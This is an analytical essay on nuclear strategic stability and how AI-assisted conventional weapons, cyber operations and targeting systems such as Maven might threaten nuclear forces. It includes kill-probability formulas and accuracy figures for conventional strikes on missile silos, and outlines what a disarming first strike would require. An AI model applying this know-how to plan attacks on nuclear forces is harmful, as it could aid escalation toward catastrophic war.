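# Strategic stability when AI strengthens conventional weapons alongside nuclear forces

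## How nuclear deterrence works and what strategic stability means

Strategic stability is the condition in which rival states see no advantage in starting a nuclear war or escalating a smaller war into one. The economist Thomas Schelling was the first to set out the underlying theory at length, in 1960. Governments have since used the term to judge weapons, treaties and war plans, often without defining it.

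Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Kristensen and Korda (2026) put the total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Russia and the United States own about 83 per cent of the usable stockpile and nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert. China has about 620 warheads and is adding more.

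### Punishment, denial and the second strike

Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening to harm the attacker in return. Deterrence by denial discourages it by making it unlikely to succeed. An army strong enough to hold a border deters this way, as does a working missile shield. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment, because no existing defence could stop a large missile attack, and even a few warheads getting through would be a national disaster. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) re-examines the case for nuclear deterrence made by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. He thought this danger made a leader's calculation easy, because nobody needs a precise estimate of the military balance to see that the loss would exceed any prize.

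The weapons a state would use to punish an attacker are also targets. A first strike is the nuclear attack that opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. If a counterforce attack could destroy nearly all of a state's nuclear forces, that state could do little to carry out its threat of punishment. Deterrence therefore depends less on the total size of an arsenal than on how much of it would survive. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) credits the strategist Albert Wohlstetter with the argument that American forces could be so exposed to surprise attack that their retaliation would do less damage than Russia had already survived in its history.

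States can protect their nuclear forces from attack in several ways, each with drawbacks. They can put missiles in reinforced underground silos, which only a very close hit can destroy. They can also field more missiles, since an attacker must use at least one warhead, and probably two, on every target. This protection is weaker if an attacker's missiles carry multiple warheads, because a single missile can then threaten up to ten silos. Kristensen and Korda point out that leaders who keep such missiles in silos may feel pressure to fire them in a crisis before losing them.

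States conceal nuclear weapons mainly on submarines, and the United Kingdom keeps at least one submarine on patrol at all times. They make missiles mobile by putting them on trucks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) explains that these are hard to hit even for an attacker who can see them, because the truck may move before its position is passed to a weapon and the weapon arrives. A disarming attack would have to solve that problem for every launcher at once. Whether better sensors and AI will solve it is a separate question. Mobile missiles tend to be less accurate and to carry less, but states accepted these drawbacks to have weapons that would survive an attack. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton 2013) found that every nuclear-armed state had road-mobile missiles, missile submarines or both.

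Raising the alert level of nuclear forces is the cheapest way to protect them from a first strike, but also the most dangerous. Bombers can stand ready to take off and submarines can leave port. At the extreme, a state can adopt launch on warning, which means retaliating when sensors indicate an attack, before it lands. This saves silo-based missiles but leaves a leader only minutes to decide whether the sensors are right. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) suggests that the United States could avoid this problem by giving up its silos and relying on submarines and aircraft, which would let it wait until it had verified that nuclear strikes had hit. Raising the alert level during a crisis is also risky because a rival that sees forces dispersing cannot tell whether their owner is hiding them or preparing to use them.

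A varied nuclear force also insures against the failure of any one part. *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability* (Chrzanowski, 1991), a paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, examined a bad case for the United States under the cuts then being negotiated, with forces at ordinary readiness and land-based missiles unable to fire promptly. Chrzanowski estimated that about 2,500 warheads would still have reached their targets. He also estimated, roughly, that the top 1,500 of some 6,000 Soviet targets held half their total value, so the retaliation looked sufficient. But the estimate depended on 132 B-2 bombers that he already doubted would exist. He also worried that a smaller force would have less redundancy, so one breakthrough in hunting submarines would take away a much larger share of what was left.

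### When striking first would pay

A short calculation shows why survival matters so much. Suppose a leader in a crisis believes that the rival will attack with probability p. Let C_f be the loss the leader's state takes if it strikes first, which comes from whatever the rival has left to fire back. Let C_w be its loss if it waits and the rival strikes first. Waiting costs C_w with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss from waiting is p × C_w. Striking first is the smaller loss when p × C_w is greater than C_f, which is to say when

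p > C_f / C_w

If the leader would lose 95 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, the threshold is 0.95, so the leader would have to be almost certain of an attack before pre-empting made sense. If the losses are 20 and 100, the threshold drops to 0.2, and believing there is a one-in-four chance of attack is enough. The loss from the rival's first strike is the same in both cases, but the leader could avoid much more of it by moving first in the second.

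This ratio is a simplified form of what Ellsberg called the "critical risk". He used utilities instead of losses, and divided the difference between peace and striking first by the difference between peace and striking second. Setting the value of peace at zero gives the ratio above. Ellsberg wanted the critical risk to be as high as possible, and listed Polaris submarines, bombers on airborne alert, and hardened or mobile missiles as ways to raise it. These all raise C_f for an attacker by protecting the other side's ability to retaliate, and none adds much to its owner's ability to strike first. With enough of them, the ratio reaches one, and a state would prefer to wait even if it were sure an attack was coming.

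Ellsberg's test case was a proposal to put unprotected, slow-firing American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. These would have made a Soviet attack more likely in a crisis, even though they added to the missiles aimed at the Soviet Union. A Soviet first strike would destroy most of them on the ground, so they would add little to C_f. But the United States would launch them all if it struck first, so they would raise C_w a lot. In invented numbers, if C_f went from 60 to 62 and C_w from 80 to 100, the Soviet threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.62.

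The test makes two strong assumptions. The first is that striking first makes war certain, so a leader who does so loses C_f even if the rival never meant to attack. The second is that waiting does no harm if no attack comes. This is false for a state that is losing a conventional war. Let L be what such a state loses by waiting even if no nuclear attack comes. The threshold becomes (C_f − L) / (C_w − L). If C_f is 20, C_w is 100 and L is 10, the threshold falls from 0.2 to about 0.11. Once L reaches 20, the leader gains by striking at any probability of attack above zero. Ellsberg saw this too, and listed defeat in a limited war, the loss of allies and domestic uprisings among the things that could erode deterrence without any change in the nuclear forces.

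Each side's p, its estimate of the chance that the other will attack, also depends on what it thinks the other fears. Schelling called the result the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". If one side has a low threshold for striking, the other has more reason to expect an attack. Its own p rises, which gives the first side more reason to worry. Ellsberg thought this spiral mattered most when both thresholds were low. The model assumes that leaders calculate, but he allowed for impulsive decisions and unauthorised launches. His answer was to leave room for error by making striking look much worse than waiting.

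### First-strike, crisis and arms-race stability

First-strike stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. In the terms above, both thresholds are near one. It depends mainly on the forces themselves, so analysts could model it. In the RAND study *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988), Kent, DeValk and Thaler compared what a side would lose by striking first with what it would lose by waiting and risking an enemy strike. They judged the American and Soviet forces not unduly unstable. They also found that cutting both arsenals would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the type and basing of weapons mattered more than their number.

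Cutting warheads can make a first strike easier if the remaining warheads are concentrated on fewer missiles. Suppose two states each have 100 single-warhead missiles in silos. An attacker needs its entire force to aim one warhead at each enemy silo. If both states cut to five missiles with ten warheads each, they have half as many warheads, but an attacker can now aim two warheads at every enemy silo with a single missile.

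Crisis stability is broader than first-strike stability. Acton defines it as neither side having, or believing it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. It depends on more than hardware, because emotion, bad advice, poor communication and misreading can push a leader to act even when exchange models show that waiting is better. First-strike stability is therefore necessary for crisis stability but does not guarantee it. Acton also thinks the Cold War literature wrongly focused on disarming attacks, which in 2013 only Russia could come close to attempting against the United States. He considers it much more likely that a frightened state would fire a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down.

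Arms-race stability is the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. The fear that drives pre-emption can also drive a build-up, but more slowly. In October 1969, during the border crisis with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put nuclear forces on alert because he expected a Soviet nuclear attack. In early 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had studied a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the summer before, and this was part of what led him to send missiles to Cuba. The alert took hours or days and the Cuban deployment took months, while building new submarines takes years. Acton therefore covers all these responses with one definition, under which a deterrence relationship is stable if neither party has or perceives a reason to change its force posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first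 in a crisis.

The definition is neat but hard to apply, because states build weapons for many reasons at once. Acton himself says outsiders cannot separate worry about survival from bureaucratic momentum as causes of China's build-up.

### A narrow meaning and a broad one

Most American definitions of strategic stability are narrow. Horowitz treats first-strike stability as its essence. War can still happen, but only if a state chooses it in response to a challenge to its core interests, not because it panics about striking second. Trinkunas and Lin describe rivals who deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during conflict, which allows for the possibility that fighting has already begun.

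Strategic stability is also defined more broadly. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START arms control talks, noted that some people use the term to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and others to mean generally harmonious relations. In the United States Institute of Peace's *Sustaining the Nuclear Peace* (2025), a bipartisan study group adopted a definition close to the first. The group calls a relationship stable when states that could destroy each other see neither a compelling need nor a viable opportunity to use military force against each other's vital interests. This definition covers conventional weapons and cyber operations as well as nuclear weapons, and it includes political relations.

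Russian officials have applied the term "strategic stability" to missile defence, imbalances in conventional forces and attempts to destabilise whole regions, which is why Acton compares their government's use of it to "diplomatic spackling paste". Many Chinese writers treat balance and symmetry as integral to the concept, and so doubt that it applies to China's relations with a stronger United States.

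Critics of the narrow meaning, including Wohlstetter, have objected that countries go to war over territory, ideology and power, and seldom merely because each misread the other as about to attack. Acton concedes this but replies that the narrow concept concerns only one route to nuclear war, which is worth closing whatever caused the crisis. His reply seems right. He adds that an account of stability has to include conventional weapons that could destroy nuclear forces or stop their owner from operating them, an amendment that matters a great deal now.

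The outcome of some arguments depends on which meaning of strategic stability is used. If every state gave up nuclear weapons and none could rebuild them, the narrow condition would hold automatically, because there would be no nuclear first strike to fear, but the broad condition might fail badly. Someone who values nuclear weapons for preventing another world war is making a claim about broad stability, and evidence about silos and submarines cannot settle it.

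The two can even conflict. The stability-instability paradox is the idea that when both sides have secure second strikes, they may feel freer to fight below the nuclear level because they are confident that neither will start a nuclear war. India and Pakistan are the usual example. According to Trinkunas and Lin, Pakistan's nuclear weapons long deterred major Indian retaliation for terrorist attacks by armed groups that Pakistan sponsored.

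In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought their most serious armed conflict in decades, which showed that nuclear weapons gave less protection against conventional attack than they had seemed to. India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. According to Kristensen and Korda, both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional, and it remained conventional. Stability failed under the broad definition but may have held under the narrow one. The absence of a nuclear strike does not prove that neither government had a reason to consider one, especially since some of the bases attacked were believed to have a nuclear role.

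## Non-nuclear weapons with strategic effects, and what AI adds

Trinkunas and Lin's first worry about new technology is that states may now be able to achieve without nuclear weapons some effects that used to require them, such as crippling an opponent's ability to retaliate. India's strikes on Pakistani bases are relevant to this worry. A disruptive conventional capability is a non-nuclear weapon or operation that can cripple a state's military or government, or threaten its nuclear forces.

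The definition depends on effects, so a weapon does not qualify just by being new, fast or autonomous. The number of weapons and their targets matter more. One cruise missile is an ordinary weapon, but a thousand might put a small country's air force out of action in a morning, though they would do much less to Russia's. Nobody can classify a weapon from its specifications alone, which will make it difficult to write a treaty covering these weapons.

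### What these weapons can do, and for how long

A disruptive capability can stop an invasion (deterrence by denial), paralyse a state's military or economy (mostly a form of punishment), or threaten its nuclear forces (counterforce without nuclear warheads). These uses differ in how long the effect has to last. A defender may have to keep hitting an invading army for weeks. Paralysis has to last longer than the government under attack is willing to endure it. An attack on nuclear forces might need only an hour, but it would have to work almost perfectly.

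The table applies this to four kinds of attack, assuming a competent defender.

| | Stop an invasion | Paralyse a military or economy | Threaten nuclear forces | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Yes, by hitting ships, bridges and depots | Yes, in large numbers | Bases, radars and command posts; silos and mobile launchers are harder | Until repair, from hours for a runway to months for a power station |
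| Drone swarm | Yes, near the front | Partly, through fuel, power and parked aircraft | Bombers in the open, radars | As long as factories replace the drones |
| Cyberattack on communications | Only alongside other forces | Briefly | Might delay orders or corrupt warnings | Minutes to days |
| Attack on satellites | Only by weakening the invader's navigation and reconnaissance | Partly | Might cut warning and communications | While a jammer runs, or until a replacement is in orbit |

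Only the missiles could do all three jobs without much help. Drones tend to have small warheads and short ranges, so Ukraine smuggled them close to Russian bomber bases for Operation Spider's Web in June 2025. Satellites are vulnerable to missiles, and China in 2007 and India in 2019 each destroyed one of their own with one. Jamming is easier to use and to stop. American electronic warfare units helped protect the bombers that attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among 'First Movers' in Strikes Against Iran*.

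Cyberattacks fit the definition least well. A cyberattack that briefly disrupts communications rarely cripples anything by itself, but it can let bombers reach their targets, and the combined operation then meets the definition.

### Finding and hitting targets

The best-documented military use of AI is the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that the data company Palantir builds for the US armed forces. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works.

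Maven first combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 sources. Before Maven, analysts consulted separate systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, said that his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

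Computer-vision models then look for targets and draw a yellow box around each candidate for a person to review. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates the first use of these models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017, relying on the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project. During the 2019 raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software correctly detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, but this did not establish who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends killed in the attack were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

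Once a user has chosen a target, Maven ranks the units that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program, which used to take eight or nine systems. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the most impressive result from an official test, but an exercise is easier than a war, and some of the gain must come from two decades of improvements in networks and computers.

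Palantir has since added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, which analysts can question in plain language. An anonymous official told Manson that these models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both figures but doesn't give the measurements behind them.

In all these cases, people use software to direct many separate strikes. A swarm in the strict sense is a group of weapons that divide the work among themselves. Ukrainian units have reportedly flown small groups of drones this way, but the large swarms of stealthy, long-range aircraft that Trinkunas and Lin discuss are still a forecast.

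### Navigation, hacking and production

Jamming satellite navigation has become routine in war. Lawfare reported that it hampered ships in the Persian Gulf when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Cruise missiles have compared the ground below them with stored maps since the Cold War, and AI lets much cheaper weapons navigate in a similar way with a camera. Ukraine has used drones that can stay on a target over the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts the pilot's link. Navigating hundreds of kilometres by camera alone is harder because cloud and darkness hide landmarks and open water has none, and there is less public evidence about how well it works.

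AI can also find software flaws. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found and patched flaws in widely used open-source code. Attacking a military network is different because the attacker may not have the code and must first learn which equipment the target depends on. Officials have not credited AI with finding the way in in any of their statements about the American cyber operations against Iran and Venezuela, so its use against a defended military network is still a forecast, based on the public record.

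The claim that AI will make weapons much cheaper to design and build is also mostly a forecast. Software is the exception. Companies already use AI to write much of theirs, and CSIS interprets a senior Pentagon official's remarks in March 2026 as a sign that the department is at least considering AI-written code. Engines and explosives still have to be made in factories. Trinkunas and Lin note that Ukraine developed its own cruise missiles and heavy drones as substitutes for American long-range weapons. This shows that a medium-sized state can build such weapons under pressure, but it doesn't show that AI made them cheaper.

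### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

The air campaign that began on 28 February 2026 is the largest test of AI-assisted targeting so far. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not give the earlier figure. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026).

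That averages about 340 targets a day, well below the opening rate. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to figures in Al-Monitor (2026). Processing speed was probably not the main constraint by then. Strikes on an opening day can draw on lists that planners have spent years preparing. The pace on later days also depends on having enough aircraft, munitions and targets worth hitting. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

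The armed forces relied on the software. Classified use of Maven rose 89 per cent from one month to the next, and use of its language models reached about 20 billion tokens (fragments of text) in a day. *Pentagon officials say Grok AI was used to fire 2,000 missiles* (Sunil, 2026) reports that a second model, xAI's Grok, also supported targeting. The usage figures don't measure results, and when Breaking Defense asked what this use had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war.

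The strategic results are much less impressive than the numbers. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son succeeded him. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The campaign did enormous damage to Iran's military but did not paralyse the state for long enough to end the war. Iran, with far weaker forces, was imposing serious economic costs by keeping ships out of the narrow strait.

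### Cyber operations against Iran and Venezuela

In June 2025, seven American B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large bunker-busting bombs on Iran's nuclear facilities (DefenseScoop, 2025). The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* describes the digital part of the operation, citing several unnamed officials. US Cyber Command used intelligence from the National Security Agency to attack an "aim point", a node such as a router or server, on a connected military system, rather than trying to break into systems inside the fortified sites. This helped prevent Iran from launching missiles at the aircraft.

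The bombers and other forces hit all three sites in less than half an hour, so the disruption did not have to last long. Cyber Command confirmed that it had supported the operation but gave no details. Jammers and stealth aircraft were also involved, so outsiders cannot tell how much the hacking contributed.

The evidence from Venezuela is even harder to interpret. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas during a power cut. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and others had been "layering different effects" to open a path for the troops. Officials later told The New York Times that hackers had turned off the city's power, restored it within minutes and interfered with air defence radar. According to SecurityWeek's summary of that report, some neighbourhoods near the military base had no power for up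 to 36 hours. Brumfield, in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, cites photographs and videos of serious physical damage at three or more substations. These accounts are compatible if a cyberattack briefly cut the city's power and bombs caused the longer local outages.

*Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the blackout was probably not decisive. Venezuela's grid had been failing for years, and American forces could have disabled the air defences by jamming or bombing them. The commentary also argues that once a military operation is under way, bombing infrastructure is more reliable than hacking it.

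Caine made a larger claim about the 2026 war with Iran. Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* quotes him as saying that space and cyber operations had left Iran unable to "see, coordinate or respond effectively". He said this continued through the first 57 hours, which RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* treats as possible evidence that cyberattacks can sustain an effect as well as open an attack. The claim comes from the attacker, which weakens it as evidence, and Iran did manage to retaliate.

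Erica Lonergan, a cyber policy researcher, told The Record that the operations against Iran and Venezuela were nearly ideal cases for using cyberattacks to support conventional forces, and that she would not generalise from them to a conflict with China. She seems to be right. Russia had less success in 2022, when it combined cyberattacks on Ukraine's power supply with missile strikes and then used data-destroying software. The results were less decisive than many researchers had expected.

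Cyber tools have another weakness as deterrents. Once a state has used or described one, the target can look for the flaw it exploits and fix it, whereas displaying missiles doesn't make them less useful. States therefore have reason to keep their cyber tools secret, and a rival may never learn about the threat that was supposed to deter it.

### Stockpiles, repair and countermeasures

A simple model shows why faster targeting does not necessarily bring more lasting disruption. Suppose an attacker has S missiles and fires a of them each day. Each missile disables one site, and the defender takes r days to repair it. Once the campaign has been going for r days, the number of sites out of action at any time is

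a × r

and the missiles last for S / a days. Multiplying the two gives S × r, the total disruption measured in site-days. The firing rate cancels out.

With 2,000 missiles and a ten-day repair time, an attacker who fires 50 a day keeps about 500 sites out of action for 40 days. Firing 100 a day keeps 1,000 out of action for 20 days. Both campaigns cause 20,000 site-days of disruption. If AI only speeds up targeting, it disables more sites at once but for less time. That could be decisive against an invasion, which a single week of severe disruption may defeat, but it helps less against a government that is prepared to wait out the strikes.

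To increase the total damage, an attacker using conventional missiles needs to fire more of them, waste fewer shots or hit targets that take longer to repair. AI might help with each of these, for instance by identifying the one transformer that would take a year to replace. All this matters much less to a nuclear attacker, because nobody will repair a destroyed city centre during the war.

The model favours the attacker because it leaves out countermeasures. Defenders can shoot missiles down, spread out their equipment, keep spare parts and build decoys. The Venezuelan forces did little of this. An analysis published by Airwars found that their air defences stood in the open without camouflage, which made them easy targets. A better-prepared opponent would also try to corrupt the attacker's data. Trinkunas and Lin point out that armed forces everywhere have a reason to attack the sensors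 that feed an opponent's AI. An attacker that fires at a target that exists only in the data wastes a missile.

### Unreliable data and misplaced confidence

Data can also be wrong even if the enemy hasn't tampered with it. On the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Breaking Defense reports at least 175 deaths. American intelligence had listed the site as military years earlier. *Pentagon investigators: series of US errors led to strike on Iranian school*, from the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), relays American reporting that satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military database.

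Horowitz argues that such mistakes arise because people misjudge a new technology in different ways as it matures. At first they overestimate it, which encourages automation bias, the habit of letting a machine make judgements that a person should make. After accidents and disappointments they may trust it too little, even as it improves, which he calls the trust gap. With experience they reach calibration, when their expectations match its performance.

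There is good evidence that people can trust technology too much or too little. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not report, and followed its bad advice even when reliable instruments showed it was wrong. As an example of too little trust, Horowitz cites Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loaders.

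Automation bias and haste may both have contributed to the US strike on a school in Minab. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, according to the report on ifeng, while Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN investigation whose sources said that the targeting platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". The Pentagon has not released its findings, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

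Speed makes both errors more likely. A cell of 20 people working twelve-hour shifts has 240 working hours a day, or about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The staff for the Iran campaign was probably much larger, but the time per target falls if commanders use AI to cut staff and raise the number of strikes at the same time.

Horowitz warns that accidents can turn an organisation against a technology. The response to Minab seems to have been the opposite. Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Using AI more for this may be sensible, since software is well suited to comparing old and new satellite images.

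For strategic stability, beliefs about a weapon can matter as much as its performance. The threshold for striking first, C_f / C_w, depends on what a leader expects to lose. Suppose a leader would actually lose 60 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, but overrates the new weapons and expects to lose only 20 by striking first. The threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.2, even though the weapons have not improved. A rival who believes the same exaggerated claims will have more reason to fear an attack. Too little trust is also dangerous, because a leader might disregard a good warning system that would have exposed a false alarm.

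Horowitz presents his stages as a conceptual model, and accepts that a little excess distrust could be useful when the task is detecting a nuclear attack. In practice, it is hard to tell which stage an armed force has reached, because that requires knowing how well the technology works. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries cannot know whether AI is making things better or worse unless they assess the effects afterwards. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but the number of strikes it aided is still classified. Armed forces can learn from repeated strikes on ordinary targets, but they would have no such chance to learn how well weapons meant to disarm a nuclear-armed state work before relying on them.

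## Could AI and conventional weapons disarm a nuclear force?

Well before the current wave of AI, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that nuclear forces had become easier to destroy. In 2006 they applied Cold War models of a nuclear exchange to modern forces and found that an American first strike could destroy the whole Russian arsenal. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued more broadly that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their weapons.

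According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of the 2017 article, missiles are now accurate enough to destroy hardened silos, better sensors are beginning to find hidden weapons, and cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to find. Most of this evidence concerns American nuclear warheads. It is less clear whether conventional weapons could destroy the same targets, or how much AI would help.

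### Accuracy against silos

Analysts estimate a warhead's chance of destroying a silo from two distances. The lethal radius (LR) is the farthest from the silo that the warhead can explode and still destroy it. The circular error probable (CEP) is the median miss distance, so half of all shots land within it. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, gives the standard formula for the chance of a kill:

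1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

*Notes on Firing Theory* (Washburn, 2002) derives the formula by assuming that errors follow a bell curve with the same width, σ, in every direction. The chance of landing farther than a distance R from the target is then exp(−R²/2σ²). This equals one half when R is the CEP, so it can be written as 0.5^((R/CEP)²). A shot fails if it lands outside the lethal radius, so its chance of success is one minus this expression, with R set to the lethal radius.

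When a weapon's lethal radius equals its circular error probable (CEP, the median miss distance), the chance of a kill is 50 per cent. Halving the CEP raises it to about 94 per cent. Doubling the yield raises it only to about 67 per cent, because the lethal radius grows with the cube root of the yield.

The best American ballistic missile had a median miss of 183 metres in the mid-1980s and 90 to 120 metres by 2010, according to Press (2023), *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*. A newer fuse, which adjusts the height of the explosion, has roughly the same effect as cutting the miss to 60 metres. In 1985, two warheads from Minuteman III, the American silo-based missile, had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo. Press puts the chance today at 96 per cent, without counting the new fuse. Submarine-launched warheads improved even more. One warhead's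 chance of destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent, according to the Belfer Center summary.

If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its silo, an attacker who fires one at each of 200 silos should expect 20 to survive. With two warheads per silo, about two survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 is 13 per cent. A third warhead per silo raises that chance to 82 per cent. Cold War planners could not use a third warhead because of fratricide, in which one explosion destroys or deflects the next warhead arriving at the same target. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*, a review of Lieber and Press's article, that accuracy largely removes this problem. Some modern warheads will still fail in flight, but those that arrive will hit, so there are no near misses that leave the silo intact and disrupt the next warhead.

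All these figures treat the shots as independent. Washburn shows that the usual method of multiplying probabilities fails when the shots share an error, such as a wrong position for the target. The warheads then land close together in the wrong place, so firing a third adds little to the chance of destroying the target.

### Conventional weapons against silos

In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) were more cautious about conventional weapons. They compared the largest American bunker-busting bomb, which explodes with the force of three to five tons of TNT, with the least powerful American nuclear weapon, at roughly 300 tons. They argued that a conventional weapon must hit a hardened target directly, while a nuclear one has a margin for error. Jamming, air defences and bad weather can all use up that margin.

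Snyder has since made a stronger case that conventional weapons could destroy missile silos. He considers cruise missiles that burrow into the ground beside a silo and explode, shaking the missile inside until it breaks. He calculates that the American Tomahawk has a lethal radius of about nine metres against a Russian or Chinese silo. With a median miss of three metres, its calculated chance of destroying the missile is 99.8 per cent. The chance for the smaller, air-launched JASSM is 92 per cent. Against harder American silos, the figures are about 98 per cent for the Tomahawk and 74 per cent for the JASSM. A direct hit isn't necessary because the area in which an explosion would be lethal is about eight times the area of a Russian or Chinese silo's cover.

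Snyder's estimates are sensitive to his assumptions. When he chose values unfavourable to the attacker for every uncertain parameter, including a four-metre miss, the Tomahawk's chance of destroying a Russian or Chinese silo fell to 80 per cent and the JASSM's to 59 per cent. A layer of material that keeps the missile from penetrating the ground might reduce these chances further. Still, he has shown that a conventional warhead could plausibly destroy a silo.

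The bigger difficulty is reaching the silos in time. The Tomahawk flies below the speed of sound and has a range of about 1,600 kilometres, so a flight near that limit takes more than an hour. Hundreds of them would have to cross defended territory and arrive almost together. A government that saw them coming could launch its own missiles before they arrived. That would be dangerous, but it would leave the attacker hitting empty silos.

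### Six requirements and the cost of meeting them

AI has a much larger role in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to do together: suppress launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy all the silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that none of these is physically impossible, but that each has been too expensive at the necessary scale, and that AI could make them cheap.

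His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other side's spending. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The attacker can then always add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

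The example depends on a hundredfold saving. Pimpale's main forecast is that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, which would only make an interceptor cost the same as a missile. The defence would still spend more than the attacker if it had to fire several interceptors at each warhead, or if the missile carried several warheads or cheap decoys.

A tenfold saving would also be hard to reach on his own figures. Two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, spent 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, according to their accounts, and another 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would still be 31 to 51 per cent of what they were. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making and launching the hardware by at least two-thirds.

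Pimpale expects savings there too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and testing, which the maker recovers from a small number of sales. This argument is good for rare components but weaker for the roughly 100,000 space-based interceptors he has in mind, because even without AI their design costs would be spread over many units.

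Pimpale dates the danger to the mid-2030s, but the software part of his forecast may arrive earlier. In his longer article, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he expected AI to complete multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published by the evaluation group METR in November 2026, reported that public models already complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, though only half the time. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

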